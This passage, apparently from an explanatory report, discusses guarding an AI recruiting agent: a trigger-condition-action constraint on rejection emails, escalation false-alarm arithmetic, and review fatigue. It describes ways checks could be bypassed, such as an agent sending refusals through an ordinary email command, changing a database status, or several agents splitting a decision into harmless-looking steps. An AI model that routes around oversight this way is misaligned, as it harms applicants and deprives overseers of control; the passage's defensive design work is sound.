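The lists also treat policing differently from the law. The EU's Annex III allows many police uses under the high-risk rules, while Anthropic generally prohibits its customers from making or suggesting law enforcement decisions, and OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for law enforcement uses. An agent can therefore comply with the AI Act and still break its supplier's terms. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page. But a supplier that sees only the requests sent to its model can't easily tell whether a recruiter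 opened the application afterwards.

### A constraint for the rejection email

The company can meet most of these requirements with one constraint on messages to applicants. In the form of trigger, condition and action, it might look like this:

```
trigger    the agent is about to send a message about an application
condition  area:    does the message concern recruitment?
           person:  is the affected person a human applicant?
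           effect:  does it refuse a job or an interview?
           review:  did a recruiter open the application and decide?
action     any answer is unknown                          → escalate
           area, person and effect are yes, review is no  → escalate
           otherwise                                      → send
```

Each question can be answered yes, no or unknown. The action lines apply from top to bottom, so an unknown answer never reaches the line that sends the message.

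| Message | Area | Person | Effect | Review | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of applicant 212, whom the recruiter turned down this morning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Send |
| Rejection of applicant 213, whose file nobody has opened | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Escalate |
| Directions to the car park before an interview | Yes | Yes | No | No | Send |
| "We will keep your details for future vacancies" | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No | Escalate |
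| Refusal sent to an agency that has offered its own staff | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Escalate |

The two kinds of escalation should go to different people. A recruiter can supply a missing review, but a lawyer should decide whether refusing the agency's offer affects a person the law covers. The lawyer's answer can then become part of the rule, so that the agent doesn't have to ask her again before the next message to an agency.

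The trigger has to cover every way of sending a message. If it applied only to a command called `send_rejection`, the agent could send the same refusal with its ordinary email command. A separate command is still useful because its use shows the message's effect without anyone interpreting the text, so only free-form messages need a classifier.

Permissions can also interfere with the constraint. If the agent has a general permission to email applicants, a program that stops at the first matching rule might never check the constraint. *Agentao* (2026), a system that allows an action, denies it or asks the user, layers its rules so that restrictions for a particular task apply even where a broader rule allows the action.

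An approval also needs limits. In Yu and colleagues' system, a confirmation is valid for one attempt, so an agent that fails needs a new one before it tries again. That seems too strict if the agent is resending an identical email after a mail server timed out, but it is right if the agent has changed the text. The applicant's file may change too. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines whether the change matters when a check blocks an action because data has changed since the agent read it. For example, a newly uploaded forklift licence might affect the recruiter's decision, but a new phone number would not.

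The company must also decide what happens when the check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the action go ahead, to avoid adding false blocks. For a rejection email, blocking is safer, because a day's delay does little harm and a rejection sent by mistake is hard to take back.

### How many escalations are warranted

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if consequential actions are rare. Suppose an office agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, 200 of them consequential, and the check classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It escalates 190 of the 200 consequential actions and misses 10. It also escalates 5 per cent of the 9,800 harmless actions, or 490. Only 190 of the 680 escalations, or 28 per cent, are warranted.

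| Design | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Warranted escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time on both kinds | 190 | 10 | 490 | 28% |
| Right 99% of the time on consequential actions, 95% on others | 198 | 2 | 490 | 29% |
| Right 95% of the time on consequential actions, 99% on others | 190 | 10 | 98 | 66% |
| Right 95% of the time on both, but checks only 1,000 messages to applicants | 190 | 10 | 40 | 83% |

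The change in the second row helps applicants most, because the check misses eight fewer consequential actions, but the recruiter would hardly notice the difference. The change in the last row helps the recruiter most and doesn't require a better classifier. It assumes that all 200 consequential actions are among the 1,000 messages, which the company can mostly ensure by choosing the trigger carefully. If the agent also rejects people by changing a status in a database, those rejections never reach the check.

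These figures are invented, and measured rates depend on what researchers count. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a study in which monitors caught most attacks but also raised alarms in 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. That figure isn't comparable with 5 per cent per action, because a run contains many actions. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* counts both blocking a safe action and asking for clarification about it as false positives. These differ a good deal for the recruiting agent, because a question takes the recruiter a minute to answer, while a block can leave an applicant without a reply.

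### What the agent cannot observe

Rules work well when the facts they depend on are in a database. Reddy and colleagues limit their claims to policies that a program can decide from the current records and the proposed command. A program can check a fare class this way, but not several of the facts in the legal definitions.

Somebody has to work out the provider's intended purpose from its documents and store it as a setting that the agent can't change, such as "recruitment: permitted with review". The setting will be wrong if that person misreads the documents, and a company that wants to avoid the high-risk duties has a reason to declare the purpose as "document management". A program can detect some contradictions, for example if an agent declared as a filing tool starts sending rejections to job applicants.

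When the agent ranks the applicants, it also has no information about how the recruiter will use the ranking. By the time it sends the rejections, a log can show which files she opened, so there is good reason to put the strictest check on the rejection instead of the ranking. But a check at that stage is too late for Colorado's notice, which applicants must get before the system influences a decision, so the company should treat the ranking as consequential from the start. If the log later shows that she opened only thirty files, the company can assume she will use the next ranking the same way.

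An agent can also influence a decision without calling a tool. The recruiter might ask the agent what it thinks of applicant 212, and it might reply that her career looks unsettled. The agent sends no email and changes no record, so a rule engine has nothing to check. Yu and colleagues expressly exclude rules about what an agent may *say* from their system. A company could have a classifier screen the agent's replies for judgements about applicants, though the classifier would make some errors, or it could keep the agent from discussing individual applicants.

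When several agents share a task, each may do something that looks harmless. One summarises job applications and mentions gaps in employment. Another sorts the summaries by length of experience, and a third offers interview slots in that order until they run out. The third agent receives only a list and a calendar, but applicants at the bottom of the list lose their chance of an interview. A constraint applied to each agent separately could classify all three tasks as clerical.

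A shared record of where data came from would help here. Yu and colleagues report that the policy engine in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* keeps such a record as a graph of which events depend on which earlier ones. A rule could then check whether the order of the interview slots depends on another agent's evaluation. The graph would show that the evaluation reached the calendar but not how much weight it had, so it fits a test like Colorado's presumption better than one that compares weights. It would also omit anything an outside supplier's agent did before passing on its results.

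### Review under many escalations

Escalation protects applicants only if someone reads the case. At five minutes each, 680 escalations a month would take the recruiter about 57 hours, more than a full working week. She will be tempted to approve them quickly, and her record of correct decisions may not reveal it. If she approved all 680 without reading them, she would still be right about the 490 false alarms, or 72 per cent of the time. The narrower trigger produces 230 escalations, which take about 19 hours, and approving all of them unread would be right only 17 per cent of the time.

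Careful inspection can sort out false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested their rules on an agent that writes and runs programs, and they examined the flagged programs themselves. Their published counts add up to 333 flagged programs, 58 of which they let through as harmless. A busy recruiter would probably do worse, because these reviewers had written the system and had no deadline from a hiring manager.

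Their counts also suggest that reviewers can save work by looking for patterns in the false alarms. In each risk category, the researchers let through either all of the flagged programs or none of them. All 58 false alarms came from four categories, such as programs that monitor the system. A reviewer who notices this can correct four rules instead of reviewing those cases one by one. In recruiting, if the recruiter has released the last forty messages about keeping details on file, the company should ask its lawyer whether that wording counts as a refusal and store the answer.

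Anthropic's standard for a reviewer is close to California's, and it is just as hard to tell from a log whether a review was "meaningful". A company can measure this better by adding invented applications from people who clearly meet the requirements to the recruiter's queue and having the agent propose rejecting them. If the recruiter approves eight of twenty such rejections, she is not reading closely enough or has too many applications to read. The test is less informative for borderline applicants, because two careful recruiters could disagree about them.

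None of this finds the 10 consequential actions that the check missed, because nobody reviews what the agent doesn't escalate. A random sample of 100 of the 9,320 actions that went ahead would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the company instead samples 100 of the 770 messages to applicants that went out without escalation, the chance rises to about 75 per cent. The company could also compare the list of people who did not get the job with the recruiter's recorded decisions. This would identify anyone who lost the job without a recorded decision, whichever command the agent used.
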